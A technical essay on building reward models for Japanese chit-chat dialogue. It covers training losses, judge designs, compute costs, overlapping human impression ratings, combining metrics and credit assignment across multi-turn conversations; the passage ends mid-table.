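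The pairwise loss has the advantage of training the model on the kind of comparison it will later make. Yoshida and colleagues' ratings don't contain such comparisons, because each conversation happened only once. A developer could pair a conversation rated 8 with one rated 3, but this would discard the size of the difference and still compare different contexts.

Suitable preference data is scarce in Japanese. Yang's *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo* describes a pairwise model that the company Preferred Networks built almost entirely from English data. The project used about 81,000 preference pairs, in English and in Japanese translation, to train a 31-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a Japanese version of RewardBench 2 was 82.9 per cent, about the same as the 82.6 per cent of a 72-billion-parameter model.

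Translation can damage this kind of data. When a translation model translated the worse reply on its own, it tended to fix the faults that made that reply worse. On test items, translating the prompt and both replies together raised reward models' accuracy by about three points. Yang also found that a reward model did best on tests translated by the same model as its training data. One version scored 85.5 on its own translator's test and 72.1 on another's. The figure of 82.9 is an average over three translators. Empathy and trust may be even harder to translate, since a polite Japanese reply can give a different impression from its English original.

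### A judge that learns to write its verdict

A developer can also keep the language model's normal last layer and teach it to write the rating, with or without an explanation. The loss is then the usual one for text, called cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \log p(t_k \mid x, t_{<k})$$

where *x* is the input and *t_k* is the *k*-th token of the verdict. If the verdict is just "7" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

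To learn explanations this way, the model needs examples, but people who rate conversations rarely explain their ratings. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write judgements, some of which used short programs to check a reply. They kept about 10,000 that reached the right verdict, fine-tuned a smaller judge on them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference pairs.

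They also trained a judge without Gemini's examples, by alternating between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the judge's own correct judgements. At 4 billion parameters, it did 1.2 per cent better than the judge trained on Gemini's examples. Training therefore seems to require correct verdicts but not examples of reasoning. When the judge scored one reply at a time, it was rewarded for scoring the preferred reply above the rejected one, so even a judge that gives numerical scores can learn from data that records only which reply was preferred.

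A reward model that generates text gives developers an explanation they can read, although it may not describe what actually determined the score. *SHE* (2025) reports that developers couldn't find out why a model that output only a number gave its scores. The paper also compares the two designs in reinforcement learning for shopping search. The system scored 77.04 without a reward model, 77.31 with the number-only model and 77.66 with the one that generated text.

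NVIDIA's results are less encouraging for rating dialogue impressions. The team trained a second model to reason about a principle before answering yes or no. It beat their single-token model on correctness, scoring 86.2 against 83.6 on RM-Bench. But it scored 83.8 against 91.6 on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labelled cases that also covers clarity, relevance and repetition. The gap was widest on avoiding repetition (82.1 against 100) and relevance (79.7 against 94.9). Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness. The two models had different base models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is some reason to expect the same problem when rating trust and empathy, because they have no correct answer to work out.

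### Making the size of an error count

Ordinary cross-entropy training on written scores also ignores how far a wrong score is from the human rating. Suppose the human rating is 7 and two judges each give "7" a probability of 0.5. Judge A puts the rest on 6, and judge B puts the rest on 1. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for both, because it depends only on the probability of the right token. But A's expected score is 6.5, for a squared error of 0.25, while B's is 4, for a squared error of 9.

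Regression-aware training uses this second kind of error. RAFT, an earlier method, adds the squared error of the expected score to the usual text loss. TRACT extends RAFT to explanations. A first model writes its own explanations, and a second model trains on them together with the original ratings. But TRACT treats every explanation as good, even one that leads to a bad score.

*REAL* addresses this with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several explanations of the same case, and each produces a set of probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. The reward for an explanation *c* is

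$$r = -(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda \log p(y \mid x, c), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\, p(k \mid x, c)$$

where *y* is the human rating and *λ* is normally 1. Judge A would get -0.94 and judge B -9.69. Training makes an explanation more likely if its reward beats the average of the others in the group. It also adjusts the digit probabilities directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, because the right rating is known.

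The researchers trained on about 100,000 scored replies and measured Spearman correlation on four test sets. The averages were:

| Method | Mistral2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| RAFT | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| TRACT | 0.62 | 0.64 | |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only for the exact score | 0.63 | 0.64 | |
| REAL | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

All rows use expected scores, and the Mistral base model was trained briefly because it couldn't keep to the answer format. REAL's advantage over TRACT came from unfamiliar test sets. On the test set closest to the training data, REAL did slightly worse than TRACT with both smaller models. Fine-tuning also didn't always beat prompting. On FLASK, one of the unfamiliar sets, the base Qwen3-32B reached 0.60 and REAL reached 0.59. Some of the reference scores came from GPT-4 instead of people.

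Squared error alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the correlation stayed at 0.63 when the researchers applied it to the single score that Mistral wrote. Two explanations that both led to a written 5 got the same reward, even if one made the judge more certain of the 5. Using the expected score gives them different rewards, much as it breaks ties for a prompted judge.

Yoshida and colleagues' linear layer is already trained with an error that depends on how far the predicted score is from the annotator's rating, so REAL would mainly add explanations, which take extra compute. Training took about 100 GPU hours for a 7B judge and 500 for the 32B one, and the judge has to write an explanation for every score. Both REAL and a linear layer need consistent numerical ratings, because if one annotator's 5 is another's 7, they will learn that inconsistency.

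### Putting the scores to work

After training the reward model, developers freeze it and use it wherever the algorithm requires a judgement. Yoshida and colleagues labelled their DPO pairs in advance by giving the reward model each context with one of the two replies appended. The dialogue model could then train on the same pairs for 120 epochs without using the reward model again.

PPO requires a score for each new reply during training, so the reward model has to stay in memory throughout, and a slow reward model delays training.

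The training data included 16,000 short dialogues. If each supplies one context, DPO needs 32,000 replies, two per context. A model that handles one metric at a time would have to run 384,000 times to score every reply on all twelve metrics. A model with twelve outputs would run only 32,000 times, because the same replies from the starting model can be used for every metric. Yoshida and colleagues trained two different dialogue models, which doubles both figures.

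The saving may be smaller in practice. If the metric comes after the conversation in the input, software can store the results of processing the conversation and reuse them for each metric. Most of the computation then happens once per reply with either design.

With PPO, a twelve-output reward model doesn't reduce the number of scorings when each run trains on one metric. The dialogue model trained for trust soon writes different replies from the one trained for empathy, so each reply needs only one score. Two epochs over 16,000 contexts, with one reply per context in each of twelve runs, would also take 16,000 × 2 × 12 = 384,000 scorings.

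### One pass or a page of reasoning

The compute needed to score a dialogue depends mostly on how much text the scorer generates. A reward model with a linear layer reads the whole conversation in a single pass and generates no text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that it therefore takes considerably less compute to run than the policy, which generates its reply token by token. A judge that writes out its reasoning is at least as slow as the policy.

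Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report less than 0.1 seconds per task for reward models that give a score directly and more than 10 seconds for those that reason first. Taking these limits as the actual times, and scoring one item after another, gives:

| | 384,000 scorings | 32,000 scorings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score, 0.1 seconds | 10.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| Written reasoning, 10 seconds | 44 days | 3.7 days |

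Developers normally score many items in parallel, which shortens all these times. The direct models in that comparison had 70 billion parameters, so a 7B scorer should be even faster.

Prices follow the same pattern. In September 2025, Qwen3-32B cost $0.018 per million tokens read and $0.072 per million written, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. If each scoring involved reading 500 tokens and writing 1,000, the 384,000 scorings would cost about $31 with Qwen and $6,336 with Claude. Roughly nine tenths of either bill would be for the written tokens. If the judge wrote only one token per scoring, the totals would fall to about $3.50 and $582.

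A prompted judge can therefore be cheap too, as long as it gives its score without reasoning. The savings from a fine-tuned scorer also have to cover the cost of its ratings. Lambert roughly estimates that a human comparison costs one dollar. At that price, the 19,200 ratings used for Yoshida and colleagues' model would cost more than three times the larger Claude bill. They avoided this expense by using an existing dataset, but a developer who wants a new metric may have to pay for new ratings.

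## What ratings and metrics does such a reward model need?

Yoshida and colleagues trained their reward model on JTransformer-Eval, a dataset that two of them had helped to collect for a study of how a chatbot's training data affects the impressions it leaves. In that study, *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems*, Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues (2021) at the Japanese telecoms company NTT built chit-chat models with 0.35 to 1.6 billion parameters, all trained first on Twitter conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on dialogues between speakers playing assigned characters, dialogues about emotional situations, dialogues about people's favourite things, or a mixture.

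### One rater per conversation

The NTT team hired 32 Japanese-speaking crowdworkers, and each of them chatted once with each of 25 systems. Every conversation had a fixed greeting, 15 turns from each side and a fixed farewell. The worker then rated 13 statements about the conversation from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). This design gives 800 conversations, but Yoshida and colleagues count 1,600, and neither paper explains the difference.

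Workers earned 300 yen, about three dollars, for each conversation. If that payment also covered the form, 1,600 conversations cost about $4,800, or 25 cents for each of the 19,200 ratings, far less than Lambert's estimate for a human comparison. The ratings were cheaper partly because one person answered many questions about a conversation they had just had.

It makes sense to ask the participants themselves about impressions. Tsuta, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2024) found that an automatic evaluator must account for the particular person in a conversation for its scores to match that person's judgements. But only one person had each conversation, so nobody can calculate agreement between raters from these ratings, and Sugiyama and colleagues report none.

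### The twelve statements

Yoshida and colleagues used twelve of the 13 statements and left out one about being absorbed in the dialogue. The last column groups them by subject:

| Metric | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyability | I enjoyed interacting with the system | The user's experience |
| Respeak | I want to talk with this system again | The user's experience |
| Ease | Continuing the dialogue was easy | The user's experience |
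| Empathetic | I was able to empathize with the system's utterances | The user's experience |
| Humanness | The system's utterances were humanlike and natural | What the system said |
| Trust | I felt that what the system said was trustworthy | What the system said |
| Consistency | The system's utterances were consistent and coherent | What the system said |
| Topic | I felt that the system had a topic it wanted to discuss | The system's apparent character |
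| Emotion | I felt that the system had feelings | The system's apparent character |
| Agency | I felt that the system was speaking from its perspective | The system's apparent character |
| Attentiveness | The system was interested in me and was actively trying to talk with me | The system's apparent character |
| Personality | I could sense the system's personality and character | The system's apparent character |

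A metric's name can be misleading. "Empathetic" measures whether the user could empathise with the system, though most people would expect it to measure how well the system understands the user's feelings. The Japanese verb for "empathise", 共感する, can also mean relating to or agreeing with what someone says, so a system could earn a high rating by sharing the user's tastes. In a sample conversation from Sugiyama and colleagues, a user mentions taking a lot of pictures in Venice, and the system replies that it likes taking pictures too.

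### Ratings that move together

吉田 and colleagues found correlations of 0.8 or more between the ratings for Humanness and the four metrics about the user's own experience (Respeak, Ease, Enjoyability and Empathetic), as well as among those four. They suggest that all five contribute to a general impression of the conversation. They also think that every rating implicitly includes naturalness, because their reward model gave fairly high scores to natural but dull replies even on metrics such as Emotion and Topic.

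A correlation of 0.8 means that two sets of ratings share about 64 per cent of their variance. The overlap between the underlying impressions may be larger, because random errors in the ratings hide part of it. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

where *R* is the reliability of each set, the share of its variance that is not random error. If both reliabilities were 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.8 would correspond to a true one of 0.94. On the other hand, a person in a good mood may give higher marks to everything on the form. That would raise the correlation even if the qualities themselves were quite different.

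Ratings of whole systems show a similar pattern. Sugiyama and colleagues compared three models, each trained on one kind of dialogue. The model trained on conversations about favourite things got the highest average rating on all 13 statements, including those about emotion and personality, which the other two kinds of dialogue should have helped with.

This overlap makes the reward model's accuracy harder to interpret. Its empathy scores correlated at 0.85 with people's Empathetic ratings, but people's Enjoyability ratings also correlate at 0.8 or higher with their Empathetic ratings. A model that had learned only how enjoyable a conversation was could therefore do nearly as well. Comparing the model's score for each metric with people's ratings on all twelve would be a useful check. If the model has learned something specific about empathy, its empathy score should match the Empathetic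 ratings better than its enjoyability score does. Neither of the 2025 papers reports this check.

### What a model learns from an empathy reward

Suppose a reward meant to measure empathy is actually 80 per cent naturalness and 20 per cent empathy, and there are two possible replies to the user who failed her driving test. Reply A is smooth but bland, and scores 8 for naturalness and 4 for empathy. Reply B is a little clumsy but responds to her embarrassment, and scores 6 and 9. The reward is 7.2 for A and 6.6 for B, so A becomes the accepted reply for DPO, and training makes the dialogue model smoother and less empathetic.

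Yoshida and colleagues' results partly fit this account. A human rater scored the naturalness of replies from 1 to 5. Training calm2-7b-chat, one of their two dialogue models, with DPO on the empathy reward raised its naturalness from 2.39 to 3.14, the largest gain from any of the twelve rewards. The reward for Humanness, the only metric that mentions naturalness, raised it only from 2.43 to 2.60. With the other model, youri-7b-chat, the empathy reward barely changed naturalness (from 1.93 to 1.97).

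The same rater also ranked the replies by how easy it was to empathise with them, and the trained versions of both models did better than the originals. Training with the reward seems to have improved the models' empathy as well, at least as the statement defines it. But there was only one rater, who judged 100 examples for each metric.

### Ways to separate the metrics

The simplest remedy is to tell raters to ignore fluency. Yoshida and colleagues told their rater to do so when ranking the replies, but Sugiyama and colleagues mention no such instruction to the crowdworkers whose ratings trained the reward model. The ranking results suggest that a person can judge another quality separately from fluency. After DPO training for Topic, youri-7b-chat's average rank improved from 1.77 to 1.36 (1 is best), although its naturalness fell from 2.13 to 1.77. After training for Ease, calm2-7b-chat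 became slightly more natural, but its rank worsened from 1.74 to 2.01. No one ranked the replies without the instruction, so it is unclear how much it helped. The rater also saw the replies side by side, which may have made it easier to compare them on one quality.

Paired comparisons work best when the two items differ only in the quality that matters. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for emotion by having their system say the same words in ten different ways. They accepted the version whose emotional tone was closest to a recorded human reply and rejected the one furthest from it. Because the words were the same, the pairs could not reward better wording. Training on them improved the system's emotional tone, according to an automatic measure.

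In text dialogue, empathy and fluency both depend on the words, so it is harder to vary one while holding the other constant. A developer could still generate many replies, keep pairs that are about equally natural, and ask people which reply in each pair shows more empathy. None of the dialogue studies here has tried this.

Anchored scales describe what each number means. For Trust, a 2 might mean that the system contradicted itself about facts, and an 8 that the user would act on what it said. A checklist replaces the scale with yes-or-no questions. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to score Chinese private chats on ten dimensions. Its checklist for social and emotional fit asks, for example, whether the speaker noticed the other person's emotion and whether comfort came before advice when the situation called for it. The score is the share of items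 that pass.

The scores distinguish these dimensions to some extent. The team's 9-billion-parameter model had the best average of 16 systems for natural style, at 0.986, but scored only 0.708 for keeping facts consistent through the conversation, well below the leaders. However, a language model filled in the checklists and no human raters took part, so the study doesn't show that checklists would make people's ratings more distinct, or that they capture an impression such as trust.

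The last remedy is to remove the general impression statistically. Sugiyama and colleagues subtracted averages to find which impressions each kind of training data affected. The table below applies a simple version of this method to their published averages. Each figure in brackets is the published average minus the model's average and the metric's average, plus the overall average of 5.41.

| Metric | Trained on emotional situations | Trained on assigned characters | Trained on favourite things |
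|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | 4.31 (-1.27) | 5.34 (-0.09) | 8.12 (+1.33) |
| Emotion | 5.53 (+0.59) | 4.66 (-0.13) | 5.69 (-0.46) |
| Personality | 5.53 (+0.28) | 5.19 (+0.09) | 6.09 (-0.37) |

The model trained on favourite things has the highest raw score for Emotion, but that score is lower than its generally high ratings would predict. Sugiyama and colleagues also found that training on emotional situations favoured Emotion and that training on favourite things favoured Attentiveness, perhaps because the favourite-things conversations contained many questions. Training on assigned characters had no clear effect on any one impression, even personality. Most of these effects passed only a loose statistical test, but they suggest that the crowdworkers were responding to more than a single overall impression.

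A developer could train a reward model on adjusted ratings like these, although neither Yoshida's team nor Sugiyama's did. For each conversation, the target for empathy would be its Empathetic rating minus its average rating over all twelve metrics. A conversation rated 8 for Empathetic with an average of 7.5 would get 0.5, while one rated 6 with an average of 4.5 would get 1.5.

The drawback is that subtraction removes much of the signal and leaves most of the noise. For two ratings with equal variance, the same reliability *R* and correlation *r*, the reliability of their difference is

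$$R_{\text{diff}} = \frac{R - r}{1 - r}$$

provided their errors are independent. With a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.25, so three quarters of the variance in the difference would be random error. A reward based only on such differences could also favour unnatural replies, and a developer would probably need to add a separate reward for naturalness.

### How noise limits measured accuracy

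Random error in people's ratings also limits how accurate any reward model can appear. If a model predicted people's stable impressions perfectly, its correlation with their actual ratings would be the square root of the ratings' reliability. Suppose stable impressions have a standard deviation of 2 and random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The reliability is then 4/6.25, or 0.64, so even a perfect model would have a correlation of only 0.8.

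The same calculation can be reversed to find how reliable the ratings must be to allow a given correlation. The 7B reward model's correlations ranged from 0.76 for Personality to 0.89 for Trust, so the ratings would need reliabilities of at least 0.58 and 0.79, respectively. These are high for a single person's rating of something as vague as personality.

One possible reason is that the 25 systems varied greatly in quality, so the differences between conversations were large compared with the errors. Another is that the reward model reads the user's turns as well as the system's. If some crowdworkers write enthusiastic messages and also give generous ratings, the model can learn to recognise them. If the same 32 people had all 1,600 conversations, each had about 50, so most of them probably appear in both the training and test sets. Recognising the worker would raise the correlation but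 help little in dialogue training, because the two replies that DPO compares follow the same user turns. Testing the reward model on workers who are not in its training data would show how much this matters.

The small test set also adds some uncertainty. With 160 conversations, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.85, so the gap between Empathetic (0.85) and Ease (0.79) is not enough to conclude that Empathetic is easier to predict.

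Averaging ratings from several people reduces noise. With three raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.64, the average has a reliability of 0.84, and the highest possible correlation rises to 0.92. But the extra raters would be reading someone else's conversation, and their impressions might differ from the participant's. A reasonable compromise is to collect only the participant's ratings for each training conversation and add ratings from several readers for the test set, where noise makes it hardest to compare models.

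### How many labels, and how varied

There is no learning curve for this reward model, so it is unclear whether 1,280 training conversations were too few or more than enough. The answer also depends on the model being trained. With the same data, the 1.8B model reached an average correlation of 0.43 over the twelve metrics, and the 7B model reached 0.81. The two started from different pretrained models, so size may not be the only reason for the gap. A developer who gets poor results may do better to try a stronger base model before paying for more ratings.

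The 19,200 ratings also contain less information than 19,200 independent ratings would. If five metrics all have correlations of 0.8 with each other, five ratings of one conversation provide about as much information on its general quality as 1.2 independent ratings. Adding another statement about the user's enjoyment would therefore provide almost no new information, while adding a conversation would provide new evidence on every metric. A developer can check whether more conversations would help by training on 160, 320, 640 and 1,280 conversations and seeing whether accuracy on the test set is still rising.

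Variety in the ratings may matter as much as their quantity. All 25 systems in JTransformer-Eval belong to one family of small models, while the dialogue models that Yoshida and colleagues trained had 7 billion parameters and a different origin. The crowdworkers had real conversations of 32 turns, but the dialogue models learned from four-turn dialogues about emotional situations, in which one person wrote both sides, according to Sugiyama and colleagues. The reward model thus had to judge new systems in a new kind of conversation, and its test correlations don't measure how well it did so.

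A wide range of systems is useful for training but can make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose the reward model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If true quality varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between predictions and true quality is 0.89. If the reward model then has to compare replies from a single dialogue model, whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors are no larger.

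### The metric changes the behaviour

Developers of a chatbot with many users can avoid paying for ratings by using the users' reactions as labels. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and as many from its users. For each reaction, such as replying at all or replying joyfully, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would produce it. They then had BlenderBot generate 20 possible replies and selected the one with the best classifier score.

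Crowdworkers compared these replies with BlenderBot's normal ones. GPT-3.5 labelled undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time. The margin below is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Reaction the classifier predicted | Margin over normal replies | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) |
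|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Any reply | -1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Selecting for any reply made controversial and unfriendly messages more common, probably because provoked users tend to answer. Selecting for joy halved the controversial messages, but Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Selecting for long replies gave the largest margin in the human comparisons but also more unfriendly messages, so a developer who relies only on an overall preference test can miss such a change.

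The researchers had also hoped to use the number of turns left in the conversation, but they couldn't train a classifier to predict it well. The results therefore concern only the next reply, not the length of the whole conversation. They come from choosing among finished replies, without reinforcement learning, so the chatbot itself never changed.

JTransformer-Eval's Respeak statement also concerns engagement, but it measures whether the user wants another conversation. A user who keeps answering because the system has annoyed her would probably give this statement a low rating. This is a good reason to pay for ratings even when behavioural data is free.

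### Joining several metrics into one reward

A developer who wants a dialogue model to be trustworthy, consistent and enjoyable has to combine several scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_{j} w_j s_j$$

where *s_j* is the score for metric *j* and *w_j* its weight. Equal weights are less neutral than they look if the metrics overlap. Five of the twelve in JTransformer-Eval largely measure the same general impression, so an equal sum would count that impression five times and consistency once.

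Arora and colleagues mixed their training data instead of adding scores. They built separate sets of preference pairs for a reply's meaning, sound quality, intelligibility and emotional tone, then trained with DPO on pairs from several sets. The weight of each criterion therefore depends on how much data its set supplies. Emotional tone had 21,600 of the 165,700 pairs, or 13 per cent.

The next table compares training on the matching reward alone with two joint versions, the first without emotion and the second with it.

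| Measure | Before | Single reward | Joint, without emotion | Joint, with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, out of 10 (higher is better) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Sound quality (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Word errors, per cent (lower is better) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Rank for emotional tone (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | | 3.00 |

Joint training reduced word errors more than the intelligibility reward did alone. But emotional tone became worse than before any training, even though the mixture included pairs that rewarded it. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reward for meaning encouraged safe, generic replies with little emotion to express. The small share of emotion pairs may also have contributed, but the study didn't test other proportions. All these measures are automatic, and the model that judged meaning came from the same Qwen family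 as the one that labelled the training pairs.

Song and colleagues tried to solve the weighting problem by adjusting the weights during training. They keep a running estimate, from 0 to 1, of the dialogue model's ability on each of their ten dimensions, and multiply the dimension's normal weight by 1.2 minus that estimate. If two dimensions have equal normal weights, one at 0.95 gets a multiplier of 0.25 and one at 0.70 gets 0.50, so the weaker one counts twice as much. Another factor reduces a dimension's weight when the score for the current dialogue is far from the estimate, on the theory that a model learns most from tasks near its present ability. The final reward is 70 per cent the fixed-weight score and 30 per cent the adjusted-weight score.

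Because of this second factor, the adjusted part of the reward could give too little weight to a bad failure on a dimension that the model normally handles well. The fixed part still counts that failure in full.

After this training, the share of dialogues in which the 27-billion-parameter model passed every item on every checklist rose from 19 to 39 per cent. The share that passed every item for context consistency rose from 87 to 95 per cent, but the share for proactivity, which includes asking questions and steering the topic, fell from 97 to 88 per cent. The adjustable weights probably explain little of either change, because the model's estimates for whole-dialogue qualities started between 0.97 and 1, which made the multipliers nearly equal. Leaving aside the second factor, the adjustment would have changed context consistency's starting share of the weight for these qualities from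 29.2 to 31.8 per cent, and proactivity's from 18.8 to 18.3 per cent.

Song and colleagues did not train a model with fixed weights alone, which would have been the direct test. Their reinforcement learning also used the benchmark's judge and its pairings of characters and scenes, so the 39 per cent may overstate how well the model would do in new conversations.

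## How can a score for a whole conversation train a single reply?

Each rating in JTransformer-Eval covers a whole 32-turn conversation, but a training algorithm changes the dialogue model one reply at a time. To use such ratings, developers have to work out how much each reply contributed to the rating. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment.

### Equal credit for every reply

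Suppose the user who failed her driving test talks to the dialogue model, and it replies four times. It first sympathises and asks what went wrong. She says she forgot to check her mirrors, and it scolds her for a beginner's mistake. She answers coldly, so it apologises and asks how she is feeling. Finally, it helps her plan for the next test. She rates the conversation 8 for trust.

The simplest way to train on that 8 is to compare whole conversations. If GRPO samples four conversations from the same starting point and they score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and -1.4. Every token the model wrote in the first conversation gets an advantage of 1.4, so the scolding becomes more likely along with everything else. A kind reply in the last conversation gets -1.4 and becomes less likely. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling users' emotions, describes this limitation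 of standard GRPO. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) likewise points out that useful questions, errors and later repairs all receive the same advantage.

These mistakes average out over enough conversations, because scolding replies turn up more often in low-scoring ones. But this takes a lot of data. Suppose scolding lowers a conversation's score by one point on average, and scores also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2. The gap would reach twice its standard error with about 32 conversations with scolding and 32 without, and scolding is only one of many habits the model has to learn about.

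### Scoring the conversation so far

Yoshida and colleagues compare possible replies to the same context instead of comparing whole conversations. They append each reply to the context, and the reward model rates the result as if it were a complete dialogue. In the driving test example, the dialogue model would write two possible second replies, perhaps the scolding and a question about the examiner. If the conversation scores 6.8 for trust with the scolding and 7.3 with the question, DPO trains the model to prefer the question. Because the context is the same, only the replies can explain the difference in scores.

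This works if the reward model can judge a conversation that has barely started, and its training data gives little reason to expect that. The raters gave their scores after finishing all 32 turns. Yoshida and colleagues trained the dialogue models on JEmpatheticDialogues, whose dialogues have only four turns, so the reward model scored at most four turns at a time during that training. They don't say whether they also trained the reward model on shortened conversations. The JEmpatheticDialogues dialogues also differ from the rated conversations in that one person wrote both sides.

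Conversation length affects some ratings more than others. A high consistency score, for example, means little after four turns, because the system has had few chances to contradict itself. Each reply should also matter less in a longer conversation. If a rating were the average quality of the system's replies, improving one reply from 4 to 8 would raise the rating by 2 in a conversation with two system replies, but by only 0.25 in one with 16. A reward model trained only on long conversations may therefore change its score too little when one reply changes, and its errors could easily hide such a small difference.

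Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes a similar problem within single replies. Some methods score a reply before it is finished, but reward models learn from finished replies, so these scores can be inaccurate. Zhang instead proposes scoring the finished reply and dividing the score among its parts using Shapley values, which average how much each part adds to the score when the parts are added in different orders. Suppose a text scores 4 with neither of two phrases, 6 with only the first, 5 with only the second and 8 with both. The first phrase adds 2 or 3, depending on the order, so it gets the average, 2.5. The second adds 1 or 2, so it gets 1.5. This method would be awkward to apply to conversations, because removing a reply leaves the user answering something nobody said.

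Developers could gauge how serious the mismatch is by cutting the 160 test conversations off after four, eight and 16 turns, scoring the shortened versions, and checking how well those scores still predict the final human ratings. A high correlation at four turns would be reassuring, though it wouldn't show that the model can choose between two replies.

### Dividing the score afterwards

Another approach is to wait until the conversation ends and ask a language model which replies deserve the credit. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) tested this on CANDOR, a set of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 159 turns each. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive they had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the rating, and prompted it to give each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero score so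 that the scores added up to the rating. They then trained a small reward model to predict these scores from text and used it to train Llama 2 with PPO.

The sum of the reward model's scores for a conversation had a mean squared error of 25 against the real rating, compared with 245 for always guessing the average rating and 172 for the best older method of dividing a rating. But an accurate total doesn't mean that the right replies got the credit, since a rating can be split among dozens of utterances in endless ways. The text-only version didn't give higher rewards to utterances that met with a positive facial expression. A second version, in which o3-mini also read descriptions of the listener's voice and face, gave those utterances slightly higher rewards than others.

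Crowdworkers compared replies from several systems and chose the system they would most like to talk to again. On CANDOR, they chose the text-only version 20.0 per cent of the time and untrained Llama 2 16.3 per cent. On a set of synthetic dialogues, they chose the text-only version less often than the untrained model, 3.7 per cent of the time against 5.3. On emotional support conversations, they chose the version with listener descriptions 39.9 per cent of the time and the untrained model 17.1 per cent, but raters found 77 per cent of the trained version's replies sensible, compared with 92 per cent of the untrained model's. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that small changes to the prompt can alter the rewards considerably.

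Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, dropped the requirement that the scores add up. They used Sotopia, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. GPT-4o rates how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. It then reads the whole conversation again and gives each utterance a credit between 0 and 1. The label for an utterance is

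$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t, \tau)$$

where *G* is the score for the conversation *τ*, and *A* is the credit for utterance *a_t*. The team repeated this for relationship building and knowledge seeking, rescaled each set of labels to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the three. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the labels from the conversation up to that point and used it as the reward model for GRPO.

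The table shows the goal scores GPT-4o gave on the hardest scenarios. In the last column, the reward model only picked the best of several replies from the starting model.

| How each reply got its label | After GRPO | Picking the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reward | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Full score for every reply | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Full score for one key reply | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Score divided so that the shares add up | 6.74 | 7.20 |
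| Separate credit for each reply, goal only | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| Separate credit for each reply, three dimensions | 7.81 | 6.85 |

Yu and colleagues' version that gave every reply the full score is the closest available test of Yoshida and colleagues' approach. In both, the reward model learned to predict the rating of a whole conversation from the context and one reply. Training on Yu and colleagues' reward model made the dialogue model worse. In principle, with enough data, such a reward model would learn how each reply changes the expected result, but their training conversations covered only 100 scenarios. The result is a reason for caution about Yoshida and colleagues' method, but it doesn't show that the method fails, because they used human ratings and a different kind of dialogue.

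It is less clear which way of dividing the credit is best. Separate credit did better after GRPO, while shares that add up did better for picking replies. Shares give equally good replies less credit in longer conversations. A score of 8 gives an average of 2 per reply in a conversation with four replies, but 0.5 in one with 16. Separate credit avoids this, but multiplying it by the conversation's score can put a mediocre reply above a perfect one. With the goal-only labels, a perfect reply gets 3 in a conversation that scored 3, while a mediocre reply with a credit of 0.4 gets 3.6 in one that scored 9.

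Hindsight seems to have mattered most. The trained model scored 7.81 with labels based on the full conversation, but 6.69, slightly below its starting point, when the labels came from a language model that saw only the conversation up to each reply. Later turns may show that a question that looked like small talk revealed what the other character wanted.

To check GPT-4o's labels, four people assigned credit to the utterances in 20 conversations. Their labels had correlations of 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's and 0.72 to 0.93 with each other's, so GPT-4o agreed with people fairly well, but usually less well than they agreed among themselves. The team had refined GPT-4o's prompt using earlier human annotations.

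People also rated the trained models, using 28 conversations for each:

| Model | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
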